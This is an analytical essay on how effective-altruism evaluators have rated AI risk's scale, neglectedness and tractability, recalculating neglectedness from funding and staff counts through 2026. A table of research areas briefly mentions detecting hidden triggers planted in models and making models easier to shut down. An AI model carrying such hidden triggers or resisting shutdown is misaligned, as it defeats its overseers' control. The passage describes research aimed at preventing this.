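According to Townsend's *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"* (2021), he based Giving What We Can's assessment primarily on the work of Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, so its agreement with them adds very little evidence. For CHAI's achievements, he refers readers to a report by Founders Pledge, which had chosen its own recommendations with help from Open Philanthropy's staff.

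In the notes, Townsend was most uncertain about whether further donations to CHAI and GovAI would reduce the risk. He didn't know how tractable the problem was, or whether the two groups were short of money rather than skilled people, and he wanted someone to investigate whether AI safety organisations needed more funding at all. In the public version, he wrote that additional funding could still make a difference. These can both be his honest view, but donors who don't read the notes see only the more confident part.

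His caution about tractability is probably the most informative part of the assessment. The assessment is one researcher's reading of other people's research, but he did not simply copy it. He started from the work of two organisations that were already directing money to AI safety, and was less sure than Karnofsky that the money would help.

Giving What We Can evaluates grantmakers rather than problems. In its description of GovAI, it explains that it doesn't evaluate individual charities. It had no information about GovAI's cost-effectiveness except that the group worked in a high-impact cause area and took a reasonably promising approach. The borrowed rating of AI risk is therefore part of the case for GovAI.

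Giving What We Can's researchers examined a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. In the grants they checked, they found that the selection process generally worked as intended, which made Giving What We Can optimistic about the grants' cost-effectiveness. It uses evaluations like this one to allocate its own Risks and Resilience Fund. These evaluations help donors who have already chosen catastrophic risks pick a fund, but they don't test whether AI risk is a good cause to choose.

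### A category that could not fall any further

Giving What We Can also rates AI as part of a wider category, which it has renamed. *Safeguarding the long-term future* was written for people who wanted to protect future generations, and listed nuclear catastrophes, runaway climate change and engineered pandemics as examples of the danger. Its successor, *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, replaces climate change with "uncontrollable AI" in the list and puts more weight on people alive today.

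Both versions call the category the least tractable of the organisation's priorities. In the older one, Townsend treated climate change as an exception because the evidence of harm was strong and people knew of tractable ways to make progress. Giving What We Can later removed climate change from its list of focus areas, after updating its recommended charities. Losing its most tractable member should have lowered the category's average tractability, but the ranking could not show this because the category was already last.

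The main example of neglect was also still the body responsible for the ban on biological weapons. Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. That figure is about biological weapons, and it would not change even if AI safety budgets grew a hundredfold.

Giving What We Can's overview of cause areas illustrates the difference in tractability with a $5,000 donation. The organisation estimates that this could improve the lives of at least 50,000 chickens if given to campaigns for farmed animals. The same amount could pay for about a week of catastrophic risk research, which might lead to a breakthrough or to nothing.

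Other people's summaries omit some of this caution. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarises Townsend as arguing that AI safety is "relatively neglected and tractable". Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI safety* says the area scores highly on all three criteria, but its explanation closely follows Hilton's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours, which called the problem only "moderately tractable". Several websites that call AI safety tractable may therefore be repeating one or two original judgments without the doubts.

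### Sandberg's ranking

In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg looked at 80,000 Hours' ratings and then gave his own, which he called rough. He put nuclear war ahead of biotechnology and AI because it seemed the most probable danger at the time. A nuclear war could break out in any year while countries keep their arsenals. With biotechnology, he thought people still had time to prepare before running into the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new but hard to change by the time its harms are clear.

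His main ranking concerns what humanity as a whole should attend to, but he makes an exception for specialised research groups deciding what to work on next, for which AI might come first. Governments already employed many people to think about nuclear war, so a few more philosophers and scientists would add little there, whereas hardly anyone was studying AI risk.

Another of his reasons, which the three criteria don't cover, was that research by such groups could help people work out how much priority AI "truly deserves". Even a finding that the risk was small would have been useful, because donors could then have moved their money elsewhere. Sandberg's ranking explicitly applied to "right now". A ranking based on current probabilities goes out of date faster for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the danger from AI depends on what the systems can do, while the danger from nuclear arsenals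 can stay much the same for decades.

### The case made to large donors

Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* bases its case almost entirely on scale. It cites a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. If that happened, they put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 14% on average.

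Multiplying the two gives about a 7% chance that such machines arrive by 2059 and lead to an extremely bad outcome. That is within Wiblin's range of 1–10%, but a few very high answers can pull an average well above what a typical respondent believes, and "extremely bad" can include outcomes short of extinction. Karnofsky also distrusted surveys like this, and Townsend warned about them.

Longview gives no figure for neglectedness. On tractability, it says the world needs AI that reliably pursues its users' goals and enough coordination to spread the solution, but it does not estimate how far a donor's money could advance either. Longview invites major philanthropists to contact its founder, Natalie Cargill, so the published case may be only the start of its discussions with them.

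Large donors need a different calculation from small ones. The usual formula estimates what one extra dollar achieves, but a large gift can make the field less neglected while the donor is still spending it. A donor with $5,000 can ignore this effect. Suppose somebody had added $100 million to the $40 million that donors gave in 2019. If each doubling of funding brings the same benefit, the average dollar of that gift would have done about half as much good as the first.

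Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which Giving What We Can had evaluated, is closing, leaving Longview with fewer small donors. The fund had collected money from more than 2,000 people and granted over $3.5 million since August 2022. By contrast, the total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

Tyler John of the Effective Institutions Project has written a longer guide for major donors, and Longterm Wiki's *The Foundation Layer* preserves its introduction. John sees a meaningful chance that AI will be able to do everything humans can within a few years. The threats he expects are loss of control, new weapons such as engineered pathogens, and a radical concentration of power. He writes that these problems have "mostly clear, tractable solutions" in machine learning research, defensive technology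 and governance.

This is a much more confident rating of tractability than Townsend's, and it covers very different kinds of work. People already know how to make protective equipment and monitor wastewater for pathogens, so some pandemic defences mostly need funding, whereas "machine learning research" names an activity that might produce a solution. John also believes that philanthropists have done as much for AI safety as governments and AI companies, with a tiny fraction of their resources. If so, past donations were very effective on average, but the next donation may have to go to a weaker project.

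The title of the guide's seventh chapter, *Why the Problem Remains Neglected — For Now*, suggests that the neglect may be temporary. In 2019 Halstead had attributed it partly to future generations' inability to vote or pay for protection, which is permanent. If the neglect is temporary instead, a donation does more good before other donors arrive, and a neglectedness rating should include the date it was made.

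In September 2026 Stan linked $40 billion a year of future giving to the stock market listings of two AI companies. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would match the $400 million Coefficient Giving granted to the field in 2025. John manages Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*, which supports the five areas the guide recommends, so he has an interest in persuading donors before the listings.

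### Dots for research areas

A donor or researcher who has already settled on AI risk needs to know which part of it to work on. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, co-wrote *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), part of a series on the EA Forum, to help with that choice. It gives twelve areas of technical research between one and three dots on each criterion. Seven of them show the range:

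| Research area | Aim | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | Models that avoid gaining more power than they need | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | AI that does original research in ethics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperative AI | AI that cooperates with people and other AI systems | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden behaviour | Finding secret triggers that make a model misbehave | 3 | 2 | 2 |
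| Adversarial robustness | Models that resist inputs designed to fool them | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | Understanding how models work inside | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberdefence | Using AI to protect computer systems | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Power-averseness gets three dots for importance because a model that doesn't accumulate power would be easier to shut down and correct, and could do less damage. It gets three for neglectedness because only a handful of people were working on it. It gets two for tractability. Hendrycks saw plenty of easy early work because almost nobody had tried anything, but the research depends on AI systems that make long sequences of decisions, a less developed part of machine learning. The shortage of researchers therefore raises both the neglectedness and tractability ratings, as it may have in 80,000 Hours' 2017 score.

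The tractability dots describe how easily researchers could make progress, which is only part of reducing the risk. Hendrycks lists several criticisms of power-averseness, including that it could make models less valuable, especially in war, and asks what military would want it without international coordination. Much of the danger would remain if a method worked in the laboratory but no army or company adopted it.

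Transparency had the opposite problem in 2022. Hendrycks considered it just as important, and it had a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the field had repeatedly missed its own goals, such as finding behaviour that another researcher had deliberately planted in a model. This money and staff had made transparency less neglected but not tractable. Nobody was working on automated moral philosophy, but it was just as hard and got only one dot for tractability.

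The dots can't be added up like 80,000 Hours' points, because a dot doesn't represent a fixed amount. Hendrycks thought that about three times as many people worked on measuring models' uncertainty as on detecting unusual inputs, and gave the uncertainty research one dot less for neglectedness. Detecting unusual inputs and adversarial robustness also differ by one dot, but the most cited paper in one of those areas had nearly ten times as many citations as the most cited paper in the other.

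The dots also depend on which researchers are counted. Hendrycks wrote that few researchers worked on cooperative AI, but a commenter pointed out that Google Scholar listed nearly 10,000 papers from 2020 on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn while interacting. Three dots for neglectedness would be indefensible if all of those papers counted. Leaving them out is reasonable if most of that work trains systems to win games rather than to cooperate safely, but for adversarial robustness Hendrycks counted a large research community regardless of its motives.

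Hendrycks also analysed whether work in each area would make AI more capable as a side effect, and chose areas where researchers could avoid this. Sjlver raised the same danger as an objection to 80,000 Hours' tractability rating, but Hendrycks covered it under a separate heading.

### A crowded field with empty parts

The dot ratings vary most for neglectedness. Nine of the twelve areas have the maximum for importance and eight have two dots for tractability, but neglectedness ranges from three fields with large communities to one where nobody worked. A single rating for AI risk would have averaged these together, making transparency look more neglected than it was and power-averseness look less neglected.

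Suppose a field has 1,000 people, and five of them work on an area that accounts for 5% of the total risk. That area has 0.5% of the people, so if it is as tractable as the rest, an extra person there does ten times as much good as in an average part of the field. The advantage disappears if the area accounts for only 0.5% of the risk, or if it is ten times less tractable. Hendrycks's dots are too coarse to show which case applies, because an area with three dots for importance might account for a fifth of the risk or a fiftieth.

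Small areas also quickly stop being neglected. In the first case, another 45 or so recruits would remove the whole advantage but would barely change the total headcount. Hendrycks expected this to happen to research on honest AI, which had three dots for neglectedness, because it was easy to interest other researchers in models that report what they hold to be true. Ratings of individual areas therefore need updating more often than a rating of the whole field.

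Some areas of AI work still receive little attention after people point them out. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill called for more work on neglected questions beyond traditional AI safety, including the welfare of AI systems, their character and the governance of space. EA Funds cited the essay when it announced a new fund for transformative AI in 2026. It said the fund was open to such areas but expected them to receive only a small minority of its grants. The fund's managers may be keeping this share low deliberately because they doubt that these questions matter as much as catastrophic risk. Or they may expect few good proposals, in which case the areas need people to start projects before they can use much more money.

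## What growing budgets and staff did to neglectedness

When 80,000 Hours gave AI risk 8 points for neglectedness in 2017, the field had about $10 million a year and fewer than 100 people. Several people have since counted its money and staff. They defined AI safety differently, but the totals have risen so much that the old score can't still be right.

### The money

The earliest yearly figures come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the site of AI Impacts, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In 2014 two institutes did almost all the work on AI safety, and by 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up the main funders' grants for 2024. The amounts below for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the rows in the *AI safety funder bulletin* of 1 November 2026.

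| Year | Amount | Source | What it covers | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | AI Impacts | Two research institutes | 9.5 |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | AI Impacts | Institutes and company researchers | 9.0 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | AI Impacts | Institutes, companies and university grants | 8.4 |
| 2017 | $9 million | Wiblin | Research and action on safe development | 8 |
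| 2020 | $50 million | Hilton | Work to reduce the worst risks | 6.6 |
| 2024 | $111 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* | Donors' grants and the US National Science Foundation | 5.9 |
| 2024 | $450–750 million | Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy, as its climate comparison implies | 4.2–4.7 |
| 2025 | $566 million | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Donors' grants | 4.5 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Grants that donors expect to make | 3.5 |

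80,000 Hours assigned only the 2017 score. The others come from applying its 2017 rubric to each amount, so every tenfold increase in money lowers the score by two points.

The sources count spending differently. AI Impacts included everyone whose stated aim was to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, including researchers at companies, and guessed that each cost $300,000. The later totals leave out company teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million). Adding this cost to the 2024 grants lowers the score from 5.9 to 5.7. The bulletin also leaves out the budgets of government institutes, and it counts some money twice because funds often give to other funds that make their own grants.

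Estimates of AI safety spending depend on what is counted, even for one funder in one year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists $63.6 million of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, puts its commitments that year at $168 million, including security and field-building. This difference changes the neglectedness score by 0.8 points. Across the whole field, the two estimates for 2024 are up to 1.7 points apart. That uncertainty is large, but the score's fall since 2017, calculated using the 2025 total, is about twice as large.

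The 2026 total is less certain than the others because much of it is a forecast. The bulletin's figure includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. In June the foundation said it was finalising AI grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Past forecasts have been both too high and too low. A reader of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* projected that the Future of Life Institute would give out $30 million in 2024, but it gave out about $5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million.

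Grants can also pay for several years of work, so counting the full amount in one year can overstate that year's spending. Coefficient Giving's recent commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. AI Impacts avoided this problem by counting money in the year when people did the work. If half of the 2026 money pays for work in later years, the 2026 score is 4.1 rather than 3.5.

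But the total leaves out some large commitments. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, as much as the entire field had in 2020.

### The people

Counts of staff have grown more slowly:

| Year | People | Source | Who counts | Neglectedness score |
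|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | under 100 | Wiblin | People working on how to make AI safe | 8 |
| 2022 | 300 | Hilton | People working directly on existential risk from AI | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 1,100 | a count cited by 80,000 Hours | Staff of organisations that describe their work as AI safety | 5.9 |
| 2025 | about 3,000 | 80,000 Hours | Anyone working on major AI risks | 5.0 |

80,000 Hours wrote "a few thousand" for the last row, and 3,000 is one reading of that phrase.

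The count of 1,100 consists of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, forecasting, advocacy and similar work. It covers nonprofits, university groups, company teams and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The same analyst had counted about 400 people for 2022, so these two figures give the closest like-for-like comparison of staff. The comparison implies that the field nearly tripled in three years, which lowers the neglectedness score by 0.9 points.

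80,000 Hours pointed out omissions in the count of 1,100, but the count also includes some people it shouldn't. Some of the listed institutes study AI ethics in general, and only part of their staff work on catastrophic risk.

Funding has grown faster than staff. The field had roughly $100,000 per person in 2017, the rate used in the rubric. By 2025 it had about $190,000 per person, assuming 3,000 people worked in it, and 2026 funding comes to about $600,000 per person for the same headcount. Part of the increase pays for computing power, which many experiments require. Part pays for higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to offer so they can compete for talent.

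AI Impacts noticed this problem in 2017. When a researcher left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the estimated cost of their work rose about tenfold, though the work itself might hardly change. If everyone in the field had moved this way, the neglectedness score would have fallen by two points without anyone new joining. The staff column avoids this error but leaves out computers, so the true figure probably lies between the two columns.

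### The 2017 score with later budgets

When the columns give different scores, the rubric uses the lower one, which for AI risk is now the score for money. The next table keeps Wiblin's scores for scale and tractability and changes only the budget. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are recalculations, not ratings published by 80,000 Hours, and the counts behind them differ in scope.

| | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 |
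|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
| Scale | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Tractability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Cost of a healthy year of life | 30 cents | $18 | $59 |

A fall of 3.5 points means that an extra dollar did about a fifty-seventh as much good in 2025 as in 2017. On the same assumptions, health in poor countries scores at most 21. AI risk's lead over it therefore shrinks from six points to between 1.5 and 2.5, which 80,000 Hours would regard as close to a toss-up.

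The last row uses 80,000 Hours' conversion between extinction risk and healthy years. By that conversion, AI work in 2017 was about 300 times as cost-effective as health treatments that provide a healthy year for $100. The ratio falls to about six with the 2025 budget and to less than two with the 2026 budget. Todd still suggested in 2026 that work on AI risk was perhaps 100 times as effective as the best global health work. That can be right only if he thinks the problem is far larger or more tractable than Wiblin did, or if he gives the future more weight than it had in the old rubric.

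Hilton's higher estimate of the risk, which earns 16 points for scale, makes up for some of the fall. To get back to 27 with the 2025 budget, tractability would then have to score

27 − 16 − 4.5 = 6.5

On the rubric, a score of 6 means that doubling the effort solves 10% of the problem, and another half point multiplies that by about 1.8. Doubling the effort would therefore have to solve roughly 18% of the problem, whereas Wiblin had assumed 1%. If annual spending is $450–750 million, as Coefficient Giving's comparison implies, the required share is 14% to 24%. At the 2026 budget of $1.85 billion, it is about 58%, so doubling that budget would have to remove more than half of the risk.

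The case for joining the field has held up better than the case for donating to it. Someone choosing a career can reasonably use the staff column instead. With 3,000 people in the field, the total is 24. With the higher scale score, a tractability of about 10% is enough to bring it back to 27.

Keeping tractability at 4 is an assumption. In February 2017, a commenter on 80,000 Hours' notice about its new scoring rules gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Doubling the project's budget pays for 1% of the drug if it has $10 million a year, and 10% if it has $100 million. The growth in funding takes two points off neglectedness and adds two to tractability, so the total stays the same.

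AI risk would have kept its total score of 27 if solving it had a fixed cost and each percent of the problem cost the same. The 2017 budget would then have covered 1% of the problem, which puts the full cost at $1 billion, less than donors expect to give in 2026 alone. Nobody in the field writes as if this year's grants will solve the problem. If each doubling of spending instead achieves about the same amount, as 80,000 Hours expects, the tractability score can stay at 4 as the field grows.

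Even so, tractability has plausibly risen somewhat. Berger reported that better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable by 2025. If doubling the effort now solves 3% of the problem instead of 1%, AI risk's score recovers one of the 3.5 to 4.5 points it has lost.

Past spending has hardly reduced the size of the problem, at least on Wiblin's figures. Spending doubled seven and a half times, from $10 million to $1.85 billion. On his figures, that removes about 7% of the risk in total, which lowers the scale score by less than a tenth of a point.

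### Money that nobody has spent yet

A donor also has to decide whether to count money that has not yet been granted. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. Most of that money depends on a very small number of people who can find and check projects. For each grantmaker Coefficient Giving doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

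One reader found this hard to believe, since he could name five organisations that would put another $10 million to good use. The reply was that some groups want money from other sources, some have plans that fall below the funder's bar, and some have plans that staff haven't yet reviewed. Only the last reason reflects a shortage of grantmakers. Projects below the bar reflect diminishing returns, since a donor with fewer good options might have funded them.

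According to the post, a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At the rubric's rate of $100,000 a person, $30 million equals the work of 300 people. That figure overstates the recruit's contribution, because the money would otherwise have gone out later. The recruit mostly spares grantees a delay, and how much that matters depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives.

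*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models what would happen if the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation's stake became available. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. The model starts from $220 million of funding in 2025, a much stricter count than the bulletin's. Yearly funding jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $920 million of it well. Unspent money builds up to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field's capacity to use money does not catch up with its income until 2033.

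On the rubric, $6.84 billion scores 2.3 and $920 million scores 4.1. The lower score suits a donor who can wait, because a dollar given in 2028 would sit behind a lot of other money waiting to be spent, while the higher score describes the work people would actually be doing. Small changes in the inputs also have large effects. If Anthropic's founders held one percentage point more of the company, that would add about $326 million a year, roughly one and a half times the model's figure for the whole field in 2025.

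80,000 Hours recommends considering where resources are heading as well as their current level. This matters more for AI risk than for most problems. A student who begins five years of training in 2026 will enter the field in 2031, when a 2026 score may overstate how neglected it is.

### What the field was compared with

Assessors were able to keep calling AI risk neglected throughout this growth partly because they came to rely on comparisons. Wiblin had also used comparisons, noting that in 2017 over 100 times as much money went to speeding up AI development as to making it safe, and 26,000 times as much went to biomedical research. But he based his score on the $10 million figure and used the ratios only as illustration. Later assessments give no score, so their claim that AI risk is neglected depends on the comparisons.

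Spending on AI development is the weakest of these comparisons because the definition of neglectedness does not include it. Founders Pledge's 2023 ratio of development to safety spending, 250 to 1, implies a safety budget of up to $240 million, which lowers the neglectedness score from 8 to as little as 5.2, even though the ratio suggests more neglect than Wiblin's 100 to 1. Faster development is a good reason to worry, but it belongs under scale if it makes a catastrophe more likely, or under tractability if it leaves less time for research. An assessor who also counts it under neglectedness raises the rating twice for the same fact.

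The rubric is meant for comparing problems, so it is fair to compare AI safety with biomedical research. Biomedical spending was once 26,000 times AI safety spending, a gap worth 8.8 points. If biomedical spending has not changed, it is about 130 times the 2026 safety budget, a gap worth 4.2 points. AI safety is still far less crowded, but it has lost more than half of its advantage on this measure.

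Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, which equals a difference of 2.6 points on the rubric. The rubric also counts spending by governments and companies, which would widen the gap. But AI safety donations are growing quickly, and the same $9–15 billion for the climate is only five to eight times the amount expected in 2026, a difference of 1.4 to 1.8 points.

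80,000 Hours compares the AI safety field with the Nature Conservancy by staff, one of the rubric's measures. But this sets a whole field beside one employer, so how neglected the field looks depends on which employer is chosen. The comparison can help someone choosing between AI safety and conservation. It doesn't show whether an extra person achieves as much in AI safety as one did in 2017, when the Nature Conservancy was 30 to 40 times the size of the field.

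In the same profile, 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is evidence that they thought the field was too small. But even a large field can be too small if the danger is great enough, so the survey cannot show how neglected AI safety is when danger is counted only under scale.

The comparisons so far are all with something larger. 80,000 Hours puts spending against factory farming at under $100 million a year, which scores at least 6 for neglectedness. In 2017 AI safety had a tenth of that $100 million and was the more neglected of the two, but its expected 2026 budget is more than 18 times the $100 million. Spending on farm animals has probably grown too, and Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its own, but the total would have had to grow enormously for AI safety to still be more neglected.

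AI safety can still be called neglected, even though its budget is now 185 times what it was in 2017. It remains much less crowded than global health, scoring 3.5 to 4.5 points out of 12 for neglectedness where global health scores 0.

### Academics and companies

Some critics thought AI risk had never been as neglected as the early counts suggested. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* disputes 80,000 Hours' estimate of fewer than 100 people in 2017 and a 2019 estimate of under $50 million a year for work on AI safety or catastrophic biological risks. Both estimates leave out academics in neighbouring areas. The essay models these academics' contribution and concludes that it is at least of the same order of magnitude as the effective altruism movement's. Its author is confident that the contribution is notable but has little confidence in the particular numbers.

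The argument depends on the large number of academics who study how to make AI systems transparent, robust to unusual inputs, or safe while they learn by trial and error. Even if only a small part of each project helps to prevent a catastrophe, together the projects may contribute as much as a small field dedicated to that goal.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that academic AI safety research receives between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The lower bound covers only academics connected with effective altruism, and the upper bound includes everyone else. The overview settles on about $1 million, plus $10 million from a National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy helped to finance. The figure is this low partly because effective altruist funders pay for most of the academic safety groups, so that money is already counted.

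The dispute has a modest effect on the neglectedness score. If academics contribute as much as the people who work on AI risk deliberately, total effort doubles and the score falls by 0.6 points. Adding the full $64 million to the 2024 grants lowers the score from 5.9 to 5.5. The score would fall by two points only if incidental work were about ten times as large as deliberate work.

There is also reason to discount the academic work heavily, because the hardest parts of alignment may need sustained attention from people trying to solve them. Someone who wants a more accurate image classifier may never work on those parts. If deliberate safety researchers produce 70% of the useful results, counting everyone else lowers the neglectedness score by only 0.3 points.

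The usual reply to the critics is that the scores for most problems on the list also leave out indirect work. Counting it for every problem would lower all the scores, and AI risk would fall in the ranking only if it benefited from more indirect work than the others do.

This reply works well when AI is compared with other tiny causes, but less well when it is compared with large ones. Another $10 million of accidental help doubles the effort in a field of $10 million, but adds only 0.1% to one of $10 billion. So the early counts probably exaggerated AI's lead in neglectedness over climate change or global health, by an amount nobody has measured well. The reply also doesn't justify the unqualified statement that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, which readers would naturally take as a count of everyone doing such work.

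Some of the growth between the AI Impacts count and the 2025 count may be relabelling, because academic attitudes to safety research have changed. Until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Safety research is now gaining ground as more people take the prospect of transformative AI seriously. A professor who has studied robustness for ten years may start to call that work AI safety and be counted as a new recruit. AI Impacts deliberately excluded work on transparency and verification that people did for other reasons, whereas the 2025 count lists several university groups that work on robustness and language models.

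The same issue is more acute for company work, because a company can have two motives for one project. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models better behaved and easier to sell, and a salary budget does not show which result a researcher intended.

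Defining safety spending too broadly gives absurd results. If it included all work to make software do what programmers want, at companies that presumably want to avoid a catastrophe, then all of the $203 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on its operations in 2022 would count, and AI risk would score zero on neglectedness. Counting only staff whose job titles mention safety is too narrow, since engineers elsewhere in a company may do the same research.

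The sensible middle course is to estimate what the companies' dedicated safety teams cost, as *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* did. It multiplied the number of safety researchers by their average salary and doubled the result, because total costs at two nonprofits were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. The resulting $32 million is probably too low, since companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do, and it dates from when the companies were far smaller. If their safety teams now cost as much as donors give, the 2026 score drops from 3.5 to 2.9.

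### Whether supporters are resources

The third column of 80,000 Hours' rubric scores neglectedness by the number of active supporters, with 8 points for 100,000 and 4 for 10 million. None of the assessors seems to have used this column for AI risk. If the number of supporters counts, the rise in public concern in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, made the problem less neglected even where it brought in no money.

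The rubric equates 100,000 supporters, 100 full-time staff and $10 million a year, which makes one supporter equivalent to $100 a year or a thousandth of a full-time worker. Because the lowest column decides the score, supporters would have affected the 2025 result only if they had numbered more than about 5.7 million. For 2026 the threshold is about 18.5 million.

Nobody has published a count of active supporters, and opinion polls can't supply one because they include people who agree with a pollster but don't contribute $100 worth of effort. The large majorities of Americans who say they want safety rules for AI would easily pass either threshold, but voters in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll ranked AI near the bottom of a list of 30 issues. Many of the people who do act are worried about jobs, schools or energy bills, so they count as supporters of work on a different problem.

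Supporters use up one another's best opportunities, so when a million people have written to their legislators, the next letter achieves little. But they make the work of a researcher who drafts a law more useful, because voters can demand that the legislature pass it. Active supporters therefore belong in the neglectedness score of someone who wants to organise a public campaign. For a donor to technical or policy research, they belong under tractability, because they affect how much the work can achieve. Including them in neglectedness as well would count the same people twice.

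## What the 2023 surge of attention did to tractability

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed human extinction caused by AI with pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers the whole world should make it a priority to reduce. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In a July poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the statement.

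Governments responded within months. In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The UK and the United States announced government AI safety institutes to test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

The 2023 surge of attention could have made AI risk more tractable. Officials who already worry about a danger are easier to persuade, and a problem that leading scientists take seriously attracts better researchers. Doubling the effort might then remove more of the risk than it would have in 2022.

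### Ratings before and after

| Assessor | Before 2023 | After 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | "Moderately tractable", but "highly uncertain" (2022) | "Tractable" (2025 and 2026) | Reworded, possibly higher |
| Coefficient Giving | "Reasonable tractability" (2016) | Experimental safety research "more tractable" by early 2025 | Rose for technical research |
| Founders Pledge | Three kinds of work to fund, no rating (2019) | Four areas to fund, one of them rated "tractable" (2024) | Not comparable |
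| Giving What We Can | Too early to say whether the problem is solvable (2021) | The same text, still online in March 2026 | None |

Only Coefficient Giving clearly reports a rise. Berger attributes the rise to better AI models, not to the events of 2023.

The change at 80,000 Hours is harder to interpret because the reasoning is almost the same in both profiles, so the more confident wording may not reflect a new judgment. Hilton published the earlier profile in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and based the rating partly on the many avenues for research. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that it was "optimistic that this problem is tractable", again because there were many approaches, though it noted that some people think success is virtually impossible without stopping all AI development. It does cite the 2023 extinction statement, but as a reason to take the risk seriously, which is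 a point about scale.

Founders Pledge took time to become more hopeful about governments. In June 2024, a year after the extinction statement, it wrote in its announcement of Barnes's guide that governments had "failed to act decisively". By mid-2026, Sammy Martin of Founders Pledge was writing that governments were moving quickly.

### The researchers' view hardly moved

None of the assessors asked the same question before and after the surge, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues did. They surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 70% of those asked in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Nearly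 all of the increase came before ChatGPT was released. Only 263 people answered this question in 2022, so chance alone could easily produce the two-point rise that followed.

Grace and her colleagues also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. 36% said it was harder than other problems in AI, and another 21% said it was much harder. The answers in 2022 had shown the same pattern. Respondents in both years considered the problem harder than those in 2016 had, and they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

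The 70% figure is weak evidence about tractability. The survey defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and its examples included policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. A researcher could want more of this research without believing that it would prevent a catastrophe or that one was likely.

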